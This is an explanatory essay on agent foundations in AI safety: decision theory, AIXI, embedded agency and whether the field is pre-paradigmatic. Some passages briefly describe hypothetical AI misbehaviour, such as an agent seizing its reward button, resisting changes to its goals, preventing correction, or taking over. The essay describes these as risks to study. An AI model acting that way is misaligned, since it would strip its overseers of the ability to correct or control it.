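# Agent Foundations as a Pre-Paradigmatic Research Programme for AI Safety

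## What agent foundations is and what it hopes to achieve

Agent foundations is the part of AI safety research that tries to define mathematically what an agent is and to prove facts about agents that would help people build safe ones. Loosely, an agent is a system whose behaviour makes sense as choosing actions to achieve goals. People and chess programs fit this description, but a large neural network is harder to classify. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and engineers can read every one of them but have no agreed way to tell whether the network contains an agent, or what that agent would be trying to achieve. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2023) includes this among the problems he wants to solve, since an answer could help people evaluate the safety of real systems. He hopes for a result about agency, which does not yet exist, comparable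 to Newton's *Principia*, which let physicists answer questions about how objects move, or to the Church–Turing thesis that a simple abstract machine can run any procedure a person could follow step by step.

### Choosing by expected utility

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from economics and decision theory. A utility function gives each outcome a number that expresses how strongly the agent prefers it. A world model is information inside the agent that it can use to predict how its surroundings will behave. Together, they give the agent a rule for choosing actions.

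Suppose a route-planning program must choose between a motorway and a back road. The motorway takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, and the back road always takes 35. In the program's world model, the chance of a jam is 30 per cent, and its utility function is minus the number of minutes. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For the motorway that is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × (−60) = −32, and for the back road it is −35, so an expected utility maximiser takes the motorway.

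If the chance of a jam rises to 40 per cent, the motorway's score drops to −36 and the program switches to the back road. It would also switch if the chance stayed at 30 per cent but the driver had a train to catch, so that arriving within 40 minutes was worth 1 and arriving later was worth 0. The motorway would then score 0.7 and the back road 1. Someone who only sees the car turn onto the back road cannot tell which change caused it.

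Daniel Bernoulli proposed utility as an inner measure of value in 1738, and von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms in 1944. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the founders of AI settled on rationality as their notion of intelligence, meaning that a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Agent foundations starts from the suspicion that this picture leaves out most of what we would need to know about a real machine.

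### The 2014 agenda and its name

The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on the risks of AI more capable than people. In December 2014 it released a research agenda called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which it announced together with six supporting papers (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). The agenda is now better known by its later title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). It names three challenges: creating an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the problems that Soares and Fallenstein thought researchers could start on immediately were about reliability.

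One of these was reasoning under logical uncertainty. For example, a box with a chute at the top and two exits at the bottom might contain a complex machine that sends a ball to one exit or the other. Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner can have the complete blueprint and still be unsure, because working out the consequences takes too long. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent is in this position whenever it reasons about the results of a plan or the effects of running a piece of software.

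Decision theory was another. The route planner above compared what would happen on each road, but a deterministic program will take only one of them, so the comparison needs a meaning for "would happen" on the other. The difficulty is sharpest when a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defecting, even though two identical programs cannot make different moves. One could reply that both moves must change together, but Soares and Fallenstein had no general answer to whether this also applies to a copy written in another programming language, or to one that matches only 98 per cent of the time.

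The agenda also covered self-modifying agents and their successors, a topic it called Vingean reflection after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds something smarter than itself cannot check every move its successor will make, because a successor whose moves it could work out in advance would not be smarter. It therefore has to trust the successor on general grounds. The natural argument is that the successor reasons as the agent does, the agent's reasoning is sound, and so the successor's is too. In formal logic this argument leads to inconsistency, which follows from Gödel's work on the limits of what a system can prove about itself.

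MIRI adopted the new title in 2016, when it started a second agenda and wanted to distinguish the two. Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed eight problems closer to the learning systems of the day. One was how to train a classifier to err in the safe direction, so that a cooking robot unsure whether cats are food would assume that they are not. MIRI planned to give each agenda about half of its time. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explained that the second agenda was meant for a future in which advanced AI came fairly soon and descended fairly directly from existing machine learning, while "agent foundations" did not depend on when or how advanced AI would arrive. The older agenda also started from the problems that researchers understood least, because MIRI expected these to need the most work and to be the most likely to change the overall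 picture.

### AIXI, and the trouble with being inside the world

The nearest thing to a finished theory of an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step AIXI sends out an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. At step *k* it picks its action by this formula:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

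The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program, run on the universal computer *U*, that might be the environment. The last sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, produce exactly the observations and rewards in question. A program of length ℓ bits gets weight 2 to the power −ℓ, which favours simple explanations, since a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the last step, *m*. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might send back, on the assumption that the agent will choose well at every later step. AIXI is therefore an expected utility maximiser whose utility is total reward and whose world model contains every environment that a computer could simulate.

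No computer can run AIXI, but theorists can still learn a good deal from it. The main objection, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make in *Embedded Agency*, is that AIXI stands outside its world, is far larger than that world, and interacts with it only through a fixed channel. They compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game, who can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy, a robot, is part of the world she is trying to change, smaller than it and made of the same stuff. Demski and Garrabrant sort the difficulties of Emmy's position into four areas, but insist that these are all aspects of one problem.

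**Decision theory** studies what it means for an agent to choose when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. Suppose ten thousand cars run the same route planner. If the planner picks the motorway in one car, it picks it in all of them, so it can't treat the chance of a jam as fixed at, say, 30 per cent. An agent's knowledge of itself can also cause problems, even in a simple choice between $5 and $10. If the agent knows it will not take the $5, it assigns that action probability zero, and calculating what would happen if it did take the $5 then means dividing zero by zero.

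An agent that reasons by proof can choose $5 over $10. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof that taking $5 pays more than taking $10, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a false condition ("it takes the $10") implies anything. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. So P has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

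**Embedded world models** are models of a world too big to fit inside the agent. Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of learning, starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out or gives less weight to those that fit the evidence badly. Its stronger guarantees assume that the true world is on the list. Emmy cannot store even one complete description of the world, partly because it would have to include a complete description of Emmy herself. If the true world is not on her list, her beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

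**Robust delegation** generalises the successor problem. An agent that learns, or that builds a more capable helper, wants its later self or the helper to keep serving its original goal. It usually cannot write that goal down in full, so it hands over a proxy. Under Goodhart's law, optimising a proxy hard tends to make it diverge from the goal it stands for. In the mildest case, a coach who picks basketball players purely by height will get a worse team than the general link between height and skill suggested. At the other extreme, an agent whose reward comes from a button has reason to seize the button.

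**Subsystem alignment** concerns conflict within the agent. Engineers often solve hard problems by searching a large space of candidate solutions, and a powerful enough search may find a solution that pursues goals, but not exactly those of whoever set up the search. Demski and Garrabrant give evolution as an example. It can be seen as selecting for reproduction, but it produced humans, who want many other things.

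### Why anyone would do the theory first

Demski and Garrabrant study these puzzles because they fear that the developers of a future AI will still be thinking with the wrong basic concepts. No one expects the puzzles themselves to appear as faults in a product, and Demski and Garrabrant do not picture an AI causing harm because it is "bad at counterfactuals". Engineers often build machines before they sort out the underlying concepts, which raises the question of why AI researchers should do the reverse.

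Soares and Fallenstein argue that certain theoretical insights should come before application where mistakes can cost lives, though they grant that in many fields the application came first. Their example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned that no mere mechanism could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a tree of possible moves and replies. The full tree is far too large to build, but the idea of it lets a programmer explain why a practical shortcut ought to work.

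Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) makes a similar case through a fictional dialogue, set in a world that has aeroplanes but no theory of gravity or orbits. A critic thinks you can reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and steering. A researcher replies that nobody can yet say how fast an ideal cannonball must fly to circle an airless Earth, and that people who cannot solve this are in no position to plot a course to the Moon. Solving the idealised problem would not guarantee a landing, but it might raise the odds above roughly zero. Altair is similarly modest, using proofs as a means of understanding rather than aiming for provably safe AI. The dialogue explains well why the mathematics looks so remote from engineering. It is weak evidence that AI is in the rocket's position, because every reader already knows that orbital mechanics was there to find.

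The heavier argument is that there may be only one chance. Altair gives this as what sets AI apart from other sciences, where experiments and prototypes do much of the work. It takes three claims to get from there to agent foundations:

- A very powerful system with the wrong goals could prevent people from correcting it, so the failure would be final.
- Experience with weaker systems is not a reliable guide to the first system with that much power.
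- Theory worked out beforehand can supply at least part of the assurance that experience cannot.

Soares and Fallenstein support the claim about finality by arguing that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and that an agent pursuing a goal would have an incentive to resist changes to that goal. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* concludes that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates the limits of experience with a space probe that nobody could reach to repair. The probe fell silent after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The investigators' best guess was that a valve had leaked vapours into the feed lines during the months of weightlessness, and that these exploded when the engine restarted.

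The obvious objection is that people are already building these systems step by step, so each generation gives researchers something to study before the next. One early reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before the capability, and thought the two would have to develop together. Altair concedes part of this in a footnote, calling it critical that a second group use experiments and better instruments to study systems as companies build them.

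Whether there must be a first critical try is also open to question. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes between a single AI agent being able to take over without help and several being able to do so together. It argues that people can avoid the single-agent case by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each system, but that other cases are harder to rule out once superhuman agents work throughout the economy. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counters that although researchers would learn many details from a long run of weak systems, systems weak enough to study safely differ in critical ways from the first dangerous ones.

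Gradual development seriously weakens the literal claim that there is only "one chance". It does less to answer the worry about what carries over from weak systems to strong ones. That depends on how much changes once a system could win a conflict with its makers, which neither side can measure today. The least supported claim is that a theory of agents would fill the gap. Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still think the effort should go into better experiments or into slowing development. Altair thinks that one more person would usually do more good by working to slow AI than by joining agent foundations, but he stays in the field because he is comparatively good at theory.

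### Three aims under one name

Altair observes that people in the field also want different things from it. Some want to know what an ideal agent should do. AIXI is one such answer, and a decision theory that reliably took the $10 would be another.

Other researchers want to know which systems are agents at all, including whether a trained network is one. An ideal such as AIXI does not answer this, because no network computes its formula. They need to know how far a system can fall short of the ideal and still count as an agent, and whether one can tell by examining its internals.

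Still others look for designs that are safe or limited in principle. One example is the quantiliser, which Demski and Garrabrant credit to a 2015 paper by Taylor. A maximiser picks the action with the highest score, but that score may well be badly wrong. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, discards all but the best-scoring fraction *f*, and picks at random from what remains. If scores under the trusted distribution are off by at most *c* on average, the quantiliser overrates its choice by at most *c*/*f* on average. Keeping the top 1 per cent therefore multiplies the possible average error by no more than 100. Somebody still has to supply the trusted distribution and estimate *c*. A quantiliser also has no special reason to build the same restraint into its successor, so the problem of robust delegation remains.

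## Why the field is called pre-paradigmatic, and whether the label fits

People who want different things from a theory of agents tend to disagree about what it should contain, and researchers usually call this situation "pre-paradigmatic". The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Dovetail, a research group in the field, explains on its page *Pre-paradigmatic* that the word means researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. Some researchers in the field reject the label, though they disagree about what is wrong with it.

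### What Kuhn meant by a paradigm

Kuhn explained the idea in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He called a scientific achievement a paradigm if it was impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do, as Newton's *Opticks* was. Later researchers learn the field from it, so they seldom argue about fundamentals and can spend whole careers on details. Kuhn called this detailed work normal science.

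In a 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn reduced the book's uses of "paradigm", which one sympathetic reader had counted as at least 22, to two. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything that accounts for the agreement within a scientific community, including undisputed formulas such as *f* = *ma*, models such as the picture of gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, and values such as a preference for numerical predictions. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, a particular solved problem that researchers imitate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and gives researchers a standard for judging the answers.

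Kuhn called the most worrying unsolved puzzles "anomalies". Scientists ignore them or explain them away if they can. If enough accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and may replace it in a scientific revolution.

### Electricity before Franklin

Kuhn's fullest example of a field without a paradigm is the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of what electricity was as there were important experimenters. One group took attraction and the production of charge by rubbing as the basic facts. It treated repulsion as a mechanical bounce and put off studying conduction for as long as it could. Another gave attraction and repulsion equal standing, but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third began with conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors, but had trouble explaining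 many attractions and repulsions. Experimenters' beliefs also affected what they recorded. Early descriptions almost never mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce didn't seem electrical.

The fluid theorists' idea of bottling the fluid led in the early 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of how the jar worked did more than anything else to win people over to his theory, even though the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. By 1780 electricians could take the foundations of their subject for granted.

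Kuhn found the same pattern in optics before Newton. Each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and chose his own supporting observations because there was no standard set that everyone had to explain. In their books, these writers argued with rival schools as much as they investigated nature.

Historians have since revised Kuhn's account of early electrical research. Home (1967), in *Francis Hauksbee's theory of electricity*, disputed the common assumption that early electricians had no theory to guide them. Hauksbee had a theory that explained almost everything then known about electricity and correctly predicted the result of at least one new experiment. Kuhn had already granted that the rival schools had real theories, so this does little to weaken his account. A later review, *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002), challenges it more seriously.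 It reports that historians now see Franklin's ideas as one stage in a long evolution rather than a revolution. If that is right, a field can mature without a single achievement that converts everyone.

By 1969, Kuhn had loosened his idea of a pre-paradigm period. He thought that each early school had its own paradigm, and that the kind of paradigm changed when a field matured. A mature paradigm provides puzzles that a clever researcher can count on being able to solve.

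### Agent foundations against the same marks

Researchers in agent foundations start from different objects. AIXI starts from all environments a computer could simulate. Logical induction starts from a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel start from a learner that has to do well even if none of its hypotheses is exactly true. John Wentworth starts from the world outside the agent and asks which summaries of it very different minds would all end up using.

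These are rivals in a weaker sense than the electrical schools were, because a theory of logical uncertainty and a theory of useful summaries could both be correct. Electricity could hardly be both a fluid running through conductors and a vapour given off by non-conductors. Researchers here disagree about which theory to develop first, and whether the others will turn out to follow from it.

The dispute over fundamentals is easy to see in the discussion under Cole Wyeth's *We are confused about agency* (2026), where one participant listed 20 systems and asked which were agents. Another, who claimed not to be confused, said yes to a nematode worm, an ant swarm and Amazon, no to evolution by natural selection, and "sort of" to a machine that extracts work from knowledge of where a molecule is. This participant found it only sometimes useful to think of the United Kingdom as an agent, regarded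 agents as a loose cluster of similar things, and doubted that AI safety needed a sharp definition. One reply was that giving up on rigour here means giving up a lot. Biologists also argue about borderline cases of life, but they have a large body of results that doesn't depend on where they draw the line.

Researchers dispute even the standard ideal of an agent, the expected utility maximiser. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* asks whether almost any sufficiently intelligent mind would become such an agent, or whether it could become something else.

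The field has more agreement on problems than on methods. According to Dovetail's page, it has no shared set of methods, but it does have a generally agreed cluster of phenomena and problems for which it is seeking a paradigm. Most people who have studied the agent whose proofs lead it to take $5 when it could have had $10 would agree that something has gone wrong. But a puzzle in Kuhn's sense comes with a good idea of what a solution would look like, and researchers have no agreed account of "what would happen if I took the other note" against which to check a proposed fix.

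Kuhn's outward signs of maturity, such as specialist journals and papers that only colleagues can read, are less helpful here. Much of the argument in agent foundations takes place in long forum posts, just as early electricians wrote books for the general reader. But Kuhn also notes that outsiders have been unable to follow research in mathematics since antiquity, so they would find the field's more technical papers hard to follow whether or not it had a paradigm.

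On balance, the label fits. Researchers in the field work on shared problems and have several candidates for an exemplar, but no candidate has shaped the work of those who prefer a different one.

### Ngo: there is a paradigm, and it has anomalies

Richard Ngo, replying to Wyeth, denies that "we're confused about agency" means that the theory of agency is pre-paradigmatic. In his view the field already has a paradigm, expected utility maximisation, whose anomalies and limitations suggest that there is a much better one to be found. His *Why I'm not a Bayesian* had also raised philosophical objections to the theory of belief that usually accompanies expected utility maximisation, in which an ideal reasoner gives every proposition a degree of confidence.

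The history of the field gives him considerable support. Expected utility theory has no settled answer for a program playing against its own copy, and standard probability theory has none for logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein could list such problems in 2014 because they had a definite theory and could see where it failed, which would have been hard without any paradigm.

Ngo compares the situation to physics before Einstein. Many equations used space and time and made accurate predictions, so someone could have argued that physicists were not confused about either concept and should work on whatever confusions mattered to their immediate problems. Ngo thinks this would have been bad advice. He wants researchers to treat the clearest anomalies as clues to a theory that would change much of how we think about agency.

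Wyeth replied that Einstein did start from a specific fault, that light has the same measured speed for observers in uniform relative motion, so the example hardly counts against working on specific faults. He added that most progress outside physics does not consist of replacing one elegant theory with another, and that AI safety is ultimately an engineering problem, closer to landing on the Moon than to discovering relativity. A third participant answered that engineers can't start until somebody understands the principles, and that AI safety is at about the stage of Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, which came decades before the Moon landing.

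Ngo and Wyeth did at least identify their disagreement. Ngo accepted that his view of how the field should progress depends on there being a clean theory of agents with limited computing power, and Wyeth sees no reason to expect one.

I think Ngo is right about the anomalies, but it doesn't quite follow that agent foundations has a paradigm. Kuhn wrote in 1969 that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners before it governs a subject. Economists use expected utility every day and are not in crisis over programs that play against their own copies, because the people in their models are not usually copies of one another. The researchers who worry about such cases are a different group, and they don't share a way of solving them. Electricity is a closer parallel than relativity. Before Franklin, nearly all the rival theories of electricity drew on a general belief that nature works by the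 mechanical action of small particles. That belief gave electricians a common vocabulary but left them free to disagree about electricity. Expected utility seems to play a similar role in agent foundations.

### Wyeth: most of the concepts already exist

Wyeth, who works on agent foundations himself, objects partly to the field's scholarship. He thinks it takes serious reading to establish that *everyone* is confused about agency, and that his colleagues tend to value cleverness over learning what academics already know. Statistics, decision theory, economics, game theory, learning theory and algorithmic probability (the theory behind AIXI's weighting of programs) all describe agents and share powerful tools. Wyeth thinks this literature is very likely enough to spell out most of the concepts the field needs. He is about 65 per cent confident that "confused" is the wrong description.

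Wyeth compares agency to biology. Living things share principles, such as evolution, and machinery, such as DNA, and thermodynamics limits what any of them can do. But they use a huge variety of mechanisms, and no single formula covers them all. He suspects that agency is similarly intricate and many-sided, and fairly well understood in outline.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on AI alignment, pointed out that one could have said the same about biology before Darwin. A naturalist who had just learned Linnaeus's classification system might well have thought the confusion was over, since every species now had a place. A biologist in 1900 also had Darwin's theory, but didn't know about the networks through which genes switch one another on and off. People usually can't tell that they lack a concept by examining the ones they have. Wyeth answered that our understanding of agency is probably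 more formal, complete and unified than biology was in 1800, though he admitted he didn't know the history well enough to be sure.

By the end, the two were closer than they had first seemed. Wyeth agreed that nobody has the concepts needed to align an AI with human purposes, and proposed saying "we are confused about AI alignment", which he considers narrower and more useful. For example, he finds it unclear what it would mean for a powerful learning system to keep its knowledge in a form that people can read, or for one system to reliably let another correct it. Both questions are about trust between people and machines, and Wyeth thinks it is a strategic mistake to study "what a mind is" when the goal is to understand "what trust is".

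Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone can take the narrower route. A mind that can modify itself may discard whichever part researchers have studied, so they first need to know which parts last, which requires a general understanding of minds. This seems to me the best argument in the exchange for the broad programme. It applies most strongly to systems that rewrite themselves extensively, and much less to a system whose makers control every change to it.

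Wyeth's main claim is that one person could assemble a unified account of agency, which he believes would explain its subject about as well as evolution and genetics explain biology, or perhaps a little worse. Somebody could test this by writing the textbook, which Kuhn thought frees researchers from having to justify every concept from first principles. Wyeth does not claim to have assembled the account, and says that the best current explanation does not compress into a short statement. Benson-Tilsen had searched several very different fields for the missing understanding and found little. So 65 per cent is a reasonable estimate, but readers have no finished synthesis to check it against.

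### Altair: a different kind of field

Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) raises a different difficulty, which is that the field is neither really mathematics nor really science. Mathematicians may choose axioms that describe nothing in the world, but Altair wants to understand something real. He works almost entirely by proving theorems, though he is not yet sure which mathematical objects they should be about. Scientists typically observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, but Altair thinks that with AI we already know the laws, because people wrote the learning algorithms, and have to work out which phenomena will follow. As of August 2025, he held that the most important of these, very powerful artificial agents, did not exist yet, and he saw no use for experiments in his work.

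Kuhn did write about the natural sciences, and a Routledge guide to his book notes that he did not see his pattern in the humanities, including philosophy. But he also thought mathematics had had firm paradigms since prehistory, so his terms can still apply to a field that proves theorems. Altair's point then reduces to the question of how researchers in such a field could tell that it had acquired a paradigm.

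Altair discussed what a paradigm is with a collaborator, Elizabeth, when they were thinking of studying how chaos theory had acquired one. They began from different definitions. Elizabeth defined a paradigm as a single solution to problems that people had thought were separate. Newton's physics, for example, explained both a falling apple and the Moon's orbit, and plate tectonics explained both mountain ranges and magnetic stripes on the ocean floor. Altair suggested that this describes how a field gets its *first* paradigm, and that Kuhn had more to say about how one paradigm replaces another.

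Chaos theory looks like a case in between. It is meant to cover the weather, the movements of the eye and a dripping tap with one set of ideas. Altair's impression is that people already had the equations and could calculate with them, but were puzzled that such simple rules behaved so strangely. They learned from the concept of chaos which systems they could hope to predict, though it didn't exactly improve their predictions. That concept is why nobody tries to forecast the weather on a particular day a year from now.

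A simple example illustrates this kind of understanding. Suppose we take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. The rule is simple and involves no chance, but a small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, on average. An error of one part in a million therefore makes the answer useless after about 20 steps, and measuring the start ten times more accurately extends the prediction by only three or four steps. Someone who knows this can explain why they can't predict *x* at step 50.

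Altair expects agent foundations to get its paradigm when someone publishes a framework and readers feel that it has settled the matter, as he thinks happened with Turing's definition of computation. Elizabeth asked whether removing confusion does any good if it doesn't lead to predictions. He thought it mostly makes research faster, and conceded that people can feel much less confused while their beliefs still make no sense. He answered "Oh, no" when she asked whether agent foundations had reduced anyone's confusion yet.

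The comparison with chaos theory is good, but I don't think it supports quite as much as Altair wants. The doubling of errors is itself a prediction, and weather records could have refuted the claim that it happens in the atmosphere. Elizabeth believed that chaos theory had improved forecasting, but they left that to be looked up. A successful theory of agents should also make testable predictions, for instance about which systems we can predict by attributing goals to them, and for how long. One critic of Altair's post likened agent foundations to string theory, a branch of physics that mostly can't be tested by experiment. Altair replied that he wants a theory of agency that does make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. For such a theory, general agreement among readers would be an early sign of a paradigm, but the predictions would still need to be tested.

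Another reader of the post doubted that a "theory of agents" was the right thing to expect. On this view, there is already a rich field that studies thinking, which includes Gödel, Chomsky, Darwin and Wittgenstein. Like philosophy, it will keep growing new branches without ever arriving at a final theory. If that is correct, "pre-paradigmatic" is misleading, because the prefix implies that a paradigm will eventually come.

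### What depends on the label

If the field lacks the right concepts, a student with two years to spend on agent foundations should look for new definitions and not worry much that her colleagues are trying others. If Ngo is right, she should take the clearest known failure of expected utility theory, perhaps the $5-and-$10 problem, and find out which of its assumptions must be dropped. If Wyeth is right, she should read a great deal of learning theory and game theory, then work on a narrow problem, such as what it means for a machine to accept correction.

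Reading the literature of the existing fields is probably the safest place to start. A student might find that the fields fit together, which would leave researchers with much less to invent. Otherwise, the student would learn where the anomalies are. But the reading takes a long time, and anyone who thinks powerful AI is close may not want to spend two years on it.

Kuhn's history also suggests how to look for new concepts. The electricians who produced the Leyden jar believed in a fluid theory that could barely account for most of the attractions and repulsions already on record. They made progress because they pursued one definite idea until it produced something that the other schools had to explain. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's remark that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion". A researcher who calls the field pre-paradigmatic has good reason to tolerate rival frameworks,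 but each framework should still be specific enough to be wrong.

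## What would count as success

Researchers who have made a framework specific enough to be wrong still need a way to find out whether it is. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* admits that its problems have no well-defined success criteria because the field is pre-paradigmatic. The group aims to find definitions that people come to agree capture the relevant properties of AI systems, and methods that solve the relevant problems. General agreement is one of several possible standards, and the same work can meet one standard and fail another. It helps to apply these standards to a definition that clearly succeeded, such as one mathematicians produced in the 1930s.

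### A definition that worked

Mathematicians used to call a function "effectively calculable" if a person could work out its values with pencil and paper by following fixed rules, as in long division. They didn't need a formal definition to show that a procedure existed, because they could produce the procedure. But they did need one to prove that *no* procedure solves a problem, because such a proof has to cover all possible procedures, including those nobody has thought of.

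Several definitions appeared within a few years. *Church-Turing Thesis*, an online reference note, dates Kurt Gödel's general recursive functions to 1934, and Alonzo Church's lambda calculus and Alan Turing's machines to 1936. Gödel built complicated functions out of simple ones by fixed rules. For example, two equations define addition: *x* + 0 = *x*, and *x* + (*y* + 1) = (*x* + *y*) + 1. In Church's calculus everything is a function, even a number, so the number 3 is the operation of applying another function three times. Turing imagined a machine that moves along a tape, reads one symbol at a time, and follows a finite table of rules for what to write and where to go next.

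These three definitions pick out exactly the same class of functions, though they look nothing alike. The proof translates between them. You can write the whole state of a Turing machine as one number, so that each step becomes arithmetic that a recursive function can do. Church's calculus can express the rules for building recursive functions. A Turing machine can rewrite Church's formulas symbol by symbol, as a person would on paper. So any function that fits one definition also fits the other two.

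A common version of the Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Church-Turing Thesis*). Nobody can prove this in the usual sense, because "effective" is an informal idea, but Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* reports near-unanimous agreement that the definition succeeds.

Several things made that agreement possible. People already had many clear examples of calculation and agreed on how to classify them. The definitions were exact, so mathematicians could prove whether they matched. Turing's machine was also recognisably a simplified model of a person calculating with a pencil, which gave people reason to think he had left nothing out.

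The definition also made it possible to answer questions that could not be answered without it. Suppose a program H could determine whether any given program would eventually stop on any given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

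Agent foundations has less to start from. Researchers agree that people are agents and rocks are not, but they have not agreed on many of the cases in between. They also have few exact definitions to try to prove equivalent.

### Deconfusion

MIRI's standard in this period was deconfusion. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update: our new research directions*, explained it as enabling people to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In his example, subtracting infinity from both sides of 8 + ∞ = ∞ seems to leave 8 = 0. Soares was confused about this at ten, as were the best mathematicians of 1700.

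Georg Cantor's work removed the confusion. He defined two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off. If you add eight items to the front of an endless list, every old item can move down eight places, so the new list pairs off with the old one and is no bigger. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer because the result depends on which items you remove. If you take all the whole numbers away from the whole numbers, nothing is left, but if you take away only those above 8, a few remain. Soares could think clearly about infinity at twenty without being as good a mathematician as Cantor, because others can learn a concept once somebody has found it. Similarly, James Clerk Maxwell put into three lines what Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to convey about electromagnetism.

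A theorem with no practical use can be a success by this standard. Soares valued logical induction because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. Better scores on a robustness test of current systems would not count if people still couldn't see how the systems worked. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, said that if she didn't accept this standard, most of MIRI's efforts would strike her as "inane".

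The obvious weakness is that researchers are judging their own clarity. Soares admitted that people had to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations. He also thought deconfusion was hard to show to outsiders, because a clearer idea usually sounds obviously true once stated. But platitudes also sound obviously true. A fairer test would be to give people who have learned the concept new questions and see whether they independently reach the same answers. For example, students who have understood Cantor will agree that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, though most would have disagreed before.

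### General agreement

Altair also treats convincing others as a test of whether someone understands a concept. He thinks a person who can never do so may still be wrong, even if they no longer feel confused. Computability passes this test easily, but AIXI does not pass it as a definition of an agent. Altair himself finds AIXI useful for comparison but insufficient for his purposes.

The significance of agreement depends on who agrees. Soares wrote that MIRI used to require an extremely close fit in "research taste" from the people it hired. He also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private by default, and listed the loss of outside feedback among the drawbacks. If a group chosen in this way agrees on a definition, its members may agree partly because of how they were chosen.

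People can also reach agreement by trimming a concept until nothing contradicts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes an example from the work of Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics and science. It concerns the conjecture that in any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. You could save the conjecture by declaring that such solids are not "normal". If you keep doing this, you end up claiming only that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds. A definition of agency that left out every awkward case would avoid counterexamples in the same way, and it would be empty for the same reason.

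Researchers might never agree, even if useful theories exist. One critic of Altair's agenda argued that intelligent systems are so complex that many theories will be partly right and none completely right. The critic expected leading scientists at the big AI companies to pick their favourites, and doubted that theoretical arguments could change their minds. If the critic is right, a definition could help engineers for years without being generally accepted.

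### A solution with unlimited computing power

Researchers in the field often begin by asking how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power. If they can't describe a solution even then, they probably don't yet understand what they are trying to do. Shannon's complete tree of chess moves provides such a solution for chess, and AIXI comes close to providing one for gaining reward in an unknown environment.

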